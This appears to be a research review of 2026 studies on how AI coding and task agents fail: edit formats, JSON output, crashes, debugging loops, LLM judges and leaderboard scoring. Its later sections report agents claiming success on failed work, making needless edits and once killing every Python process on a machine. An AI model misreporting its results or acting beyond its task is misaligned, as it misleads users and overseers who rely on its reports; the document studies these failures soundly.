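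*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to compare ordinary text-based tools with tools that let the agent refer to a function by name, for example `User.load`. The name-based edit tool finds the function, adjusts the indentation and rejects any change that would leave a syntax error.

| Model | Failed edits per task, text tools | Failed edits per task, named functions | Solved, text tools | Solved, named functions |
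|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 | 0.25 | 60.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 | 1.09 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.91 | 0.22 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 10.2 | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 | 12.0 | 13.2% | 13.0% |

GPT-5-nano's score doubled, mainly because it delivered a patch more often. With the text tools, it ended 233 of 500 runs with an empty patch, compared with 36 when it could name functions. Among runs that did produce a patch, its success rate rose from 37% to 44%. By the same calculation as for Fusion and plain AIDE, about 16 of the 21 points it gained come from delivering more patches and 5 from better ones. Its failed edits increased, however. Kim and colleagues explain that it now found the right place in the code and kept attempting edits, where it used to stop.

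GPT-5 made 88% fewer failed edits but solved only six more tasks. A strong model usually recovers from a failed edit, so these failures mostly waste time and money. When Kim and colleagues removed only the new edit tool from GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks it solved fell from 62.0% to 60.6%, but the cost of running all 500 tasks rose from $102 to $141. Qwen3-8B's empty patches fell from 179 to 138, but it didn't solve any more tasks, so the extra patches must have been wrong.

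### Structured output from nine models

Programs that use a model's answer as data often require it as JSON. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tests how often nine OpenAI and Anthropic models meet this requirement. The tasks are questions about general knowledge and company finances, not coding. In each run, the model lists the people, places or organizations in the question, collects facts about them, and then answers. Each of these three steps must produce a JSON object that follows a schema, which lists the required fields and the rules for their values, such as a 250-character limit on one field.

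The prompt contains the schema and an instruction to return only the JSON object. A program then validates the reply. If it finds an error, the model gets the error message and up to three more attempts. A run has three steps, so a run without errors takes three attempts.

| Model | Failed attempts | Completed runs | Attempts per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 142 of 166 | 9.36 |
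| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | 82 of 82 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 70 of 70 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 50 of 50 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | 69 of 70 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | 84 of 84 | 3.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 84 of 84 | 3.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | 85 of 85 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | 82 of 82 | 3.11 |

Of all 3,997 attempts, including those from some runs with looser schemas, 28.2% failed. But Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of the 1,126 failures, and the failure rate without it is 9.3%. Seven of the nine models completed every run, so their failures only led to additional attempts.

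Verma separates formatting errors from schema violations. The most common formatting error was a code fence, the line of three backticks that marks the start and end of code in a chat window. A fence makes the reply unreadable as JSON even if the object inside is valid. A schema violation is a problem with the data itself, such as text that is too long. Verma didn't check whether the answers were true, so a correct answer of 420 characters fails a 400-character limit that a shorter, false answer passes.

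The two kinds of error often occur together. Of the 681 failed replies in a code fence, 327 (48.0%) were valid once Verma removed the fence. The other 354 also broke a rule, nearly always a length limit. Counting every fenced failure as fixable by removing the fence would therefore overestimate the number of replies fixed by a factor of about two.

Some failures are due more to the schema than to the model. Length limits caused 18 of Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures, and the overruns were typically small, such as 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma checked the same stored replies against higher limits, all 18 passed and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

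### How common these failures are now

The best models now rarely make pure formatting errors, at least with simple formats. In Verma's August 2026 tests, the three GPT-5.6 models and Opus 4.8 made none in 1,052 attempts. All 47 of their failures were schema violations, and a later attempt passed in every case.

Newer models aren't always better at this. Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, but its successor, Sonnet 5, used one in 41 of 313. The two tests had somewhat different settings, which may explain part of the increase.

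Aider's leaderboard tracks edit errors on 225 difficult programming exercises. Each model gets a second attempt after seeing the test results, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. Writing its edits as diffs, OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, solved 88.0% of the exercises, and 91.6% of its edits were well formed, according to Steel.dev's copy of the leaderboard. Malformed edits may explain some of the 12% it didn't solve, but a successful second attempt can also hide an error in the first.

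In real projects, most failures of capable models now have causes other than output format. *Coherence Collapse* analyzes failed runs by GPT-5 and several large Qwen models using the SWE-agent harness. In 64% to 69% of these runs, the agent changed the right functions but the patch was still wrong. Format errors are still common when a model has to use an unfamiliar format, such as diffs for Grok 4, or when a small model has to copy text exactly.

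### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and picking one. Constrained decoding rules out all tokens that would break the format at this point and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, the new probability is

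$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \text{ in } A,$$

and zero for every other token. Suppose a model would start its reply with a code fence 60% of the time, with an opening brace 30% of the time and with an ordinary word 10% of the time. A JSON object must start with a brace, so the brace now has a probability of 100%. The software repeats this for every token. To know what is allowed next, it translates the format into a state machine, which keeps track of the current position, for example inside a field name or after a colon. Nested data also requires a memory of which brackets are still open.

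Constrained decoding would have prevented Haiku 4.5's fences. It could also enforce Verma's length limits and the rule for identifiers, although the supported rules vary by software. It can't enforce rules that need a separate calculation, such as requiring a reported number of facts to match the number listed. It also can't finish an object if the model runs out of tokens halfway, as GPT-5.4-mini did with its programs in FindStatBench.

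### Repair, error messages and retries

Without constrained decoding, the receiving program has to handle format errors after the model has produced them. Automatic repair takes the least compute because it fixes harmless deviations without calling the model again. For example, the program might remove a code fence, or accept a search text that differs from the file only in spacing. The repair may be wrong, so a well-designed tool changes the file only if exactly one place matches.

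Next, the program checks the repaired output. If an error remains, the program tells the model what is wrong, and the model tries again until it succeeds or reaches the limit on attempts. Verma's published counts show how Haiku 4.5 moved through a version of this loop without automatic repair. "Steps" are the parts of a run that each need a valid object.

| Attempt | Steps that reached it | Failed | Failed with a code fence |
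|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| 2 | 475 | 235 | 165 |
| 3 | 235 | 144 | 0 |
| 4 | 144 | 24 | 0 |

Haiku 4.5 used a code fence in every first attempt, although the instructions forbade it. Of the 475 steps, 451 eventually succeeded. Removing the fences automatically would have let 261 steps succeed after the first attempt without any extra calls, more than the 240 that succeeded on the second.

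All 24 steps that never succeeded ended with a text that was too long. The text in the same field had already been too long in the first attempt, but the checking program couldn't read past the fence and reported only that the reply wasn't valid JSON. When an error message first mentioned the length limit, the model had one or two attempts left. Across all models, 32% of the error messages left out a violation for this reason. Verma suggests removing the fence before checking, so that the first message names the broken rule. This seems sensible, but nobody has tested whether it would save attempts. Verma also had no control group that retried without an error message, so we can't tell how much the messages helped compared with trying again without one.

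### Do format rules make answers worse?

A format rule could lower the quality of an answer even if the model follows it perfectly. Verma cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues that found models reasoned worse under format restrictions even when parsing errors were rare. One plausible reason is that a strict format may leave the model no room to reason before it answers. Constrained decoding can also force an unlikely choice. If an identifier has to begin with a letter, the model can't write `888_7th_avenue` and has to start with a letter instead. The result may be `building_888_7th_avenue`, which is fine, or a name that refers to something else.

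Willison (2024) reports that Aider compared programs written as ordinary text with programs written inside a JSON object. JSON makes code harder to write because quotation marks inside the program must be escaped. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 60.8% of tasks with ordinary text, 57.6% with JSON and 56.9% with a strict mode that enforces the format. For the May version, the difference was only 0.4 points. Willison cautions that the further drop in strict mode may not be statistically significant.

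The strongest evidence against a general penalty comes from a training experiment. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) on the same code changes, each in a different format, and measured the average share of tasks each copy solved across five sets of editing tasks.

| Output format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Whole code | 57.1% |
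| Diff with line numbers, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| Diff with line numbers and surrounding lines | 33.2% |
| Diff that quotes the surrounding lines, without line numbers | 54.4% |
| Rewrite of each changed function | 57.3% |

Wrong line numbers did the most damage. Cheng and colleagues' program applied these diffs at the given line without checking the text there, so a wrong number put a good change in the wrong place. The formatting error then produced a wrong program, and anyone who saw only the result would blame the model's programming skills. Adding line numbers to the code the model read raised the second diff format's score only from 33.2% to 37.7%.

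Rewriting whole functions did not reduce accuracy, and the same was true for a model twice the size. Cheng and colleagues think this is because complete functions resemble the code in models' training data, whereas a diff consists of fragments. So a format seems to reduce quality when it requires something models are bad at, such as counting lines, and not merely because it has rules. This only partly answers Tam and colleagues, who were concerned with reasoning rather than code edits.

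These results seem to contradict the finding that Claude 2 did worse with whole files. File length probably explains the difference, since files in real projects can be very long. Aider's *Editing format* describes whole files as the easiest format for a model but warns that they use many tokens and limit how large a file it can edit. Cheng and colleagues also trained models to choose whichever format was shorter for each change. Combined with rewriting functions or smaller blocks, this approach matched the accuracy of writing out the whole code and cut cost and waiting time by more than 30% on long code.

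### Whether to blame the model or the harness

If a different edit tool can raise a model's score tenfold, format errors arguably measure the harness rather than the model. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Position*. They list nine harnesses that ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8%. Claude Code, made by the model's own developer, scored lowest. Formats probably explain only part of this gap, since harnesses differ in many other ways. Like Vats and Golev, Gorinova and colleagues conclude that such scores compare whole systems rather than models.

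But users receive the model and the harness together, and a patch that doesn't apply is no use to them, however good the idea behind it. The objection is right about what causes many failures, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the score.

Not all format errors are the harness's fault. Haiku 4.5 used code fences despite a clear instruction not to, while Opus 4.8 received the same instruction and never used them. Users need models to follow a stated format, and some models do this better than others. The case for blaming the harness is much stronger when a competing company designed the format for its own models, as with Grok 4 and Codex-style diffs.

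A harness is easier to change than a model, so a developer who can choose the edit tool shouldn't reject Grok Code Fast 1 because it solved only 6.7% of tasks with diffs. A customer who buys a finished product can't change the edit tool and should judge the product by its results. To show the influence of both the model and the harness, Gorinova and colleagues propose that every leaderboard entry name its exact harness and include at least one test in which something other than the model changes.

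## How generated code breaks before anything is delivered

An edit can apply cleanly and still leave a program that doesn't run. One small fault often loses an otherwise good solution, because a program that stops halfway usually writes no result. The damage depends on when the fault appears.

| Fault | Example | When the program stops |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | One closing bracket too many | Before the first line runs |
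| Missing package | The code imports a library that isn't installed | Usually within seconds |
| Wrong column name | The code asks for `price`, but the file has `Price` | When it reaches that line |
| Memory overrun | The code loads every image at once | When the memory is full |
| Timeout | Training needs ten hours and the limit is nine | At the limit, with all the time gone |

An agent loses a few seconds to a syntax error, but it can lose hours of training to a wrong column name in the last line, where the program saves its predictions.

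### Crashes and timeouts in 1,700 programs

*MLE-World* tested its predictor on 1,700 held-out programs that AIDE had written for MLE-bench tasks. Of these, 525 ran cleanly, 1,094 crashed, and 81 hit the time limit or stopped after an interrupt.

The two-thirds crash rate overstates how often AI-written programs crash, because most crashes happen within seconds and the sample was balanced between fast programs, which ran for at most five seconds, and slow ones. The researchers took 100 programs from each of 17 tasks. Of the other 497,056 programs, which were used to train the predictor, 52.3% crashed, 40.7% ran cleanly and 7.0% timed out or stopped after an interrupt.

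| Python error | Typical cause | Crashes in the sample | Share of crashes, sample | Share of crashes, training programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueError | Data with the wrong shape or content | 230 | 21.0% | 28.0% |
| SyntaxError | Code that breaks Python's grammar | 161 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| TypeError | An operation on the wrong kind of object | 133 | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| NameError | A variable that the code never defined | 115 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
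| AttributeError | A function that the object doesn't have | 104 | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| KeyError | A missing column or dictionary entry | 86 | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| RuntimeError | Various faults during execution | 53 | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| FileNotFoundError | A wrong path | 43 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Others | Import errors, bad list positions and more | 169 | 15.4% | 13.4% |

Syntax errors make up nearly twice as large a share of crashes in the sample, which is expected because they always appear immediately.

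The training programs don't show how often each kind of failure naturally occurs either. The researchers removed duplicates and failures they blamed on the machine, including some caused by its memory limit, so memory overruns are probably undercounted. The programs were written by five Qwen models, none of which was a leading model. Of these programs, 41.6% were attempts to repair an earlier one, so a bug that survives repair can appear several times.

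A program may run without an error and still write no submission file, as happened with at least 3,327 of the 202,408 clean training programs. But a crashed program rarely ends the whole run. Most runs of plain AIDE, which used one of the same Qwen models, still ended in a valid file.

### Why multiplying the steps is a poor forecast

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and needs all of them. If each step works with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent gets no second try, the probability of success is

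$$P = p^n .$$

If a task takes 20 steps and each works 98% of the time, the agent's probability of success is $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, so it fails about one task in three. For the agent to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

Agents that can debug do get a second try. If the agent notices and repairs a failed step with probability $r$, the formula becomes

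$$P = \bigl[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,\bigr]^n .$$

With $r = 0.9$, each step eventually works 99.8% of the time and $P$ rises from 0.67 to 0.96.

The simple formula can be far off. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5 on research tasks, and 84.9% of its tool calls ran without an error. If a task needed 20 such calls and the agent couldn't recover from any failure, the formula would give it about a 4% chance of success. The agent produced a valid result for the main part of its task in 12 of 15 runs, partly because it recovered from some errors and partly because not every call was necessary.

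The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If each of 20 steps works 98% of the time on average, the chance that all of them work can be anything from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no run has more than one failure, and 98% if the failures all occur in the same runs, for example because the agent misread the task.

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from 57 tasks that involve reconstructing images from scientific measurements, such as MRI scans or radio signals from a black hole. Each task has a module that prepares the data, one that models the physics, and a solver that reconstructs the image. In one test, models were given a correct plan and unit tests, wrote the functions in these modules, and had up to ten rounds to fix each function. A module counts as correct only if all its functions pass. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and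 the $p^n$ prediction for a module of average size.

| Module | Functions that pass | Functions per module | Predicted share of correct modules | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 83.7% | 8.1 | 24% | 75% |
| Physics model | 91.2% | 9.9 | 40% | 61% |
| Solver | 82.4% | 7.2 | 25% | 49% |

The predictions are much too low because the failures cluster. All 75 failed functions for data preparation are in 14 of the 57 modules. Failures cluster partly because agents sometimes used up their rounds without producing a module that compiles, so all its functions failed together. This happened in 28.2% of the failures across the seven models. Differences in module size also explain part of the gap between the predictions and the results.

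### Correct plans and correct modules

Chen and colleagues also had the models plan each task, and domain experts judged the plans. In a third test, the models had to solve the task from start to finish, with up to five rounds of corrections. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6's complete solution succeeded, depending on how the model had done in the other two tests on the same task.

| | Correct plan | Flawed plan | All tasks |
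|---|---|---|---|
| All modules correct | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| At least one module wrong | 8 of 22 (36%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| All tasks | 13 of 29 (45%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 17 of 57 (30%) |

Success was most common when both the plan and the modules were correct, but 12 of the 17 successes came on tasks where the model had got at least one wrong. The model wrote new code in the third test, and error messages helped it correct some mistakes. In a task on CT scans, it used mismatched array sizes and a large reconstruction error to find a working solution. In the black hole task, its plan oversimplified how the image changes over time, but the test images changed so slowly that the result was good enough.

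Correct parts didn't guarantee success either. Chen and colleagues attribute the two failures in the best group to integration problems, such as mismatched data shapes or variable names between parts.

These counts are small. The best group has only seven tasks, so a 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 36% to 92%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between correct and flawed plans (45% against 14%), but it could easily explain the difference between correct and faulty modules (46% against 25%). The data therefore don't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the plan matters more than the individual functions.

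### What a debugging loop changes

In a debugging loop, the agent runs its code, reads the output and tries again. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured the effect on 17 tasks from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. Six models first wrote each program in a single reply, without running it. They then repeated the tasks with two harnesses. SimpleAgent only lets a model run Python and submit, while OpenHands also offers file editing, a terminal and a browser.

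Each model had five attempts per task in each setting. The table shows how the number of successes changed from the single-reply setting for all 102 combinations of model and task.

| Change from a single reply | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved (from no successes to at least one) | 10 | 9 |
| More successes than before | 31 | 22 |
| No change | 49 | 53 |
| Fewer successes than before | 11 | 13 |
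| Lost (from at least one success to none) | 1 | 5 |

With only five attempts, chance alone will move some combinations up and others down. SimpleAgent improved 41 combinations and worsened 12, which is too lopsided to be chance. The result for OpenHands is less clear, with 31 improved and 18 worsened.

DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most. Its success rate doubled from 32.9% to 65.9% with SimpleAgent, and on a task about a vibrating bar it went from failing all five attempts to succeeding in all five. GPT-5.6 Luna gained little. With SimpleAgent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its chance of three successes in a row stayed at about 38%.

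A debugging loop also creates new ways to fail. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single-reply attempts, but with OpenHands it used up its two-million-token budget all five times without submitting anything. Across all models, 83 of 510 OpenHands runs hit a token or time limit, compared with 9 of 510 for SimpleAgent. Another two OpenHands runs ended without a submission.

Hamdi and colleagues' counts imply that the better harness depends on whether these lost runs count:

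| | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a submission, of 510 | 501 | 425 |
| Correct submissions | 355 | 322 |
| Correct, share of submissions | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Correct, share of all runs | 69.6% | 63.1% |

OpenHands leads SimpleAgent by five points among runs that submitted something but trails by more than six among all runs. Survivorship bias probably accounts for part of its lead. At least 64 of its 85 lost runs came from Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the remaining runs include relatively more from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest success rates. Still, the better harness depends on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% with OpenHands and 75.3% with SimpleAgent. The two harnesses also differ in their prompts and internet access, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop.

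A loop can only fix errors that the agent detects. SimpleAgent accepts a submission if the last program the agent ran ended without an error, but that program may have tested very little. Hamdi and colleagues had AI judges examine the 249 runs in which the agent submitted a wrong program. The judges found that the agent had tested too few kinds of cases in 73.1% of these runs, and that its tests shared a mistake with its code in 28.5%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement being calculated, so an answer of zero would have passed.

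Having a separate model write the tests might help. Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the code while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description, without seeing the code. The pair succeeded in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 82.4% for Astra and 87.1% for Fable when each worked alone and replied only once. But neither model was tested alone with a debugging loop, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the second agent.

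### Failures without an error message

Long tasks often fail without an error message that would prompt the agent to act. The tasks in ResearchGym come from five machine learning papers published in 2025. The agent receives the data, the older methods and the grading code, but not the paper's new method, and has to beat the best older method (the baseline). It has 12 hours and $10 to spend on the language model.

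The GPT-5 agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and, on average, produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. The successful run alone would suggest that the agent was better than the researchers. On a task about explaining predictions from time series, it scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the paper's own method.

To test whether the low success rate came from a lack of ideas for better methods, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of each paper's idea. The agent then completed 56.2% of the sub-tasks but still didn't beat any baseline, which suggests that execution was a major obstacle.

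Some runs lost hours because the agent didn't recognize a failure. In one, Claude Code started a training job that crashed, and the log file stopped growing at 12:57 PM. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the file at least six times and noted that the timestamp hadn't changed, but it assumed the output was delayed and kept waiting. An agent that could run several jobs at once made the opposite mistake, canceling three jobs after 52 minutes because it took their empty logs as a sign of failure. In another run, an agent tried to clean up duplicate processes with a command that stops every Python program on the machine, including the agent itself.

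Other agents also left much of the work unfinished. Given up to 24 hours and $20, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6% of the sub-tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43.2%. These models date from late 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

### Applications that score zero

A complete application can fail in more ways than a single program. The benchmark *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, March 2026) gave 16 models up to five hours to build each of 50 web applications from a written description. An AI agent then used each application in a browser, for example to create an account, write a post and comment on it. The score is the share of these workflows that pass, and an application that doesn't start gets zero.

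Among the top five models, 12.8% of applications scored zero, compared with 73.2% among the bottom five. Most of the applications that scored zero started but didn't pass a single workflow. Only 14.0% of the bottom five's applications failed to start, and all of the top five's started.

Tran and colleagues conclude that better models score higher mainly because they get fewer zeros, and their averages support this. The top five models average 55.6% and the bottom five 9.3%. Excluding zeros, the averages are about 64% and 35%. By the same calculation as for Fusion and plain AIDE, fewer zeros account for about 30 of the 46 points between the two groups, and better scores on the other applications account for about 16.

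One fault can block many workflows at once. For example, a user who can't log in can't do much else. Problems with login and permissions caused 20.4% of the failed workflows in applications that started, and missing features caused another 46.7%. Outside services add more things that must work, and applications that needed them scored lower. Averaged over all models, the score was 34.2% for the 37 applications that needed neither email nor payments and 13.5% for the seven that needed both.

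Models that tested their applications more often in a browser tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26 times per application and had 9 scores of zero, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9 times and had 14. Testing probably helps, but stronger models may also test more. The number of edits barely correlated with scores (0.09).

### Judges that don't run the code

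Running code takes time and a secure environment, so some developers have a language model read the code and judge whether it is correct. This is difficult for a model. *MLE-World* tested how well DeepSeek-V4-Flash could predict what programs would do. The model named the right error for 66.5% of the programs with a syntax error and recognized 21.0% of those that timed out. The paper's specially trained predictor scored 100% and 61.7%.

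*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a case in which an AI judge missed severe damage to generated code. The study tested three versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 421 Python problems: the original, one trained further with rewards from tests, and one trained further with rewards from an AI judge. Fetanat compared answers saved from an earlier experiment with new ones generated later on different hardware. The original model's answers were invalid Python 0.4% of the time in both runs. For the judge-trained version, the share of invalid answers rose from 0.42% in the saved run to 66.90% in the new one, nearly always because of an extra or mismatched closing bracket, and the test-trained version got almost as bad.

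After the change, the share of problems for which the judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, approved at least one of the judge-trained version's 32 answers per problem fell only slightly, from 96.67% to 93.95%. The next table uses the new answers and counts a problem as solved if at least one of 128 answers meets the condition.

| Condition | Original model | Judge-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| The judge approves the answer | 97.2% | 96.4% |
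| The judge approves it and the syntax is valid | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| The answer passes the tests | 44.2% | 28.3% |

The judge's scores were high because it approved 60.6% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers, and the many attempts gave it more chances to make this error. Even if a judge approved only 10% of invalid answers, independently of each other, the chance that it would approve at least one of 32 would be $1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 97\%$.

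Part of the gap between the judge and the tests exists because many of the problems don't mention the function name that the tests require, so a correct answer can fail. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's score on one of the two problem sets rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. The judge was still wrong to approve invalid code, since none of the 70,239 invalid answers passed the tests.

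This is a single incident with a small model and an older judge, and Fetanat couldn't determine what caused the damage. Newer judges may well catch more. But it takes almost no effort to follow Fetanat's proposal and report the share of answers with valid syntax next to any judge's score. Python can check syntax without running the code. The check wouldn't detect a missing package or a wrong column name, since those faults appear only when the program runs.

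## When a finished output is still not usable

A patch can apply cleanly and run without an error but leave the bug in place. This failure is harder to notice than a crash or a missing file, and the completion rate counts the patch the same as a correct one.

### Submitting a patch and fixing the bug

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compares how often models submit a patch with how often the patch works. Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, using the same minimal harness. The submit rate is the share of runs that ended with a patch, and the resolve rate is the share of runs whose patch passed the benchmark's tests. These rates correspond roughly to the completion rate and the delivered score. The fourth column below is the resolve rate divided by the submit rate.

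| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Resolved, of runs with a patch | Tasks with five wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 |

Each percentage column has a different leader. GPT-5 submits most often, Claude resolves the most overall, and Gemini's patches are the most likely to work. Ranking the models by submit rate would put Gemini last, although it resolved more than GPT-5 and far more than Llama 4.

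Gemini's six-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. On almost every task, either all five of a model's runs passed or none did, so 250 runs provide little more information than 50 would. Claude's first place is much more certain, because it had the highest resolve rate every time Mehta resampled the results.

Good leaderboards already report the resolve rate, but a company that uses an agent rarely has a ready-made test for each fix. Its staff often have to judge a run by whether it finished and returned a patch. Staff using this check would miss the failures on the 19 tasks where GPT-5 submitted a patch five times and failed the tests each time. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure. It accounts for 68% of GPT-5's unresolved runs and 80% of Llama 4's, compared with 16% of Gemini's.

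Mehta thinks the agents misread the bug report the same way each time, because the five wrong patches for a task resemble each other far more than patches for different tasks do. This similarity is weak evidence, since any two patches for the same bug tend to share file and variable names. Comparing the wrong patches with correct ones for the same task would be a better test.

Some of these patches may also have been correct. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. But this probably explains few of the failures. The research organization METR (2026) had maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 31 patches that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1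 of 27 tasks. Faulty tests seem most likely on the eight tasks that no model in Mehta's study resolved.

Simple instructions didn't help much. When Mehta told GPT-5 to explain the bug and its plan before editing anything, its resolve rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%. When it had to write a failing test first, the rate was 44.0%.

In another experiment, Mehta repaired the bug before the run but still gave the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. The models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did so least often, leaving the code alone in 40% of runs. A submit rate counts these needless edits as completed work.

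### When the agent says it is done

A false success is a run that the agent reports as done although the result is wrong or incomplete. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such reports in tau2-bench, where agents from eight model families handle customer requests such as refunds and flight changes. The benchmark checks the database at the end, so Advani could compare each agent's last message with what had actually happened. In the 1,730 failed runs, the messages fell into three types:

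| Type | Example of a last message | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| False success | "your refund of $245 has been processed" | 35.6% |
| Honest failure | "transferring you to a human agent" | 43.5% |
| Unclear | Claims and admits failure at once, or does neither | 20.9% |

The share of false successes was 45% on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, but only one domain has them, so something else about the telecom tasks could explain the difference.

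Coding agents did worse on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve apps for email, shopping and payments. The agent records its own verdict, "success" or "fail", in a database. Of 1,879 failed runs with a verdict, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as "success". Those agents used models from the GPT-4o era, so current ones may report their failures more accurately. But Advani left out two agent designs that reported success in every run they completed.

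For users, the more important figure is how often a claim of success is true. Agents on tau2-bench succeeded in 8,146 runs. If they claimed success in all of those runs, about 7% of all their success claims were false. On harder tasks, a claim of success can be nearly worthless. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on scientific work in which they analyze data and hand in a set of files. The table shows 970 runs by ten models with Claude Code as the harness, with counts reconstructed from the published percentages.

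| Final message | Complete | Incomplete | Share complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains wording that the work is done | 109 | 641 | 14.5% |
| Contains no such wording | 12 | 208 | 5.5% |
| All runs | 121 | 849 | 12.5% |

Seeing a claim of completion in the final message raises the estimated chance that the work is complete only from 12.5% to 14.5%. Many of the incomplete runs were nearly complete, so for those runs the claim was close to accurate. But 61.2% of runs that scored below 50 out of 100 also ended with such a claim.

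One cause is that agents accept weak evidence that they have succeeded. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) gave agents 35 tasks that each required installing a tool that searches for bugs or measures performance, then running it on an open-source project. Agents sometimes stopped after the tool printed its version number, after it ran on a toy file, or after they built the project but skipped the analysis. They consistently claimed more successes than the researchers could confirm by hand.

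Agents also sometimes fail to recognize that they have succeeded. In one run, an agent completed the analysis and correctly reported three warnings, but an outdated status message led it to believe that its environment had failed.

Bouzenia and colleagues built their own agent, in which a separate judge looks for evidence such as warnings that refer to the project's files. With Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded on 94% of tasks, compared with 77% for the best existing agent. The agent also works in fixed stages and shortens long logs, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement.

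A judge that only reads the record of the run does much worse. Advani asked five models to spot false successes on tau2-bench and scored them by how often they rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the exact task requirements. Confident wording misled the judges. A simple program that compares word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but unlike the judges, it was trained on labeled examples. A company would need to label some of its own agent's failures to train such a program.

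### Why a high average can hide incomplete work

Many benchmarks run a list of checks on each output and report the average share that pass. Suppose two agents each do ten tasks with ten checks per task, and both pass 90% of the checks. The first agent fails one check on every task, so it completes none of them. The second fails all ten checks on one task, so it completes the other nine.

As with the steps of a long task, the outcome depends on how much the failures cluster. With $n$ equally weighted checks per task and an average pass rate of $m$, the share of tasks that pass every check can be anywhere from

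$$\max\bigl(0,\;1 - n(1-m)\bigr) \quad\text{to}\quad m .$$

*GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for agents that write 47 small browser games. Some checks inspect the source code, and others test the game by playing it in a browser. Strict success requires a game to pass all the source checks and all the browser checks for required features, about 21 checks for an average game. The last column below shows how many games would achieve strict success if each check failed independently at the agent's usual rate.

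| Model | Browser checks passed | Strict successes, of 47 | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 26 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 21 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 24 | 11 |

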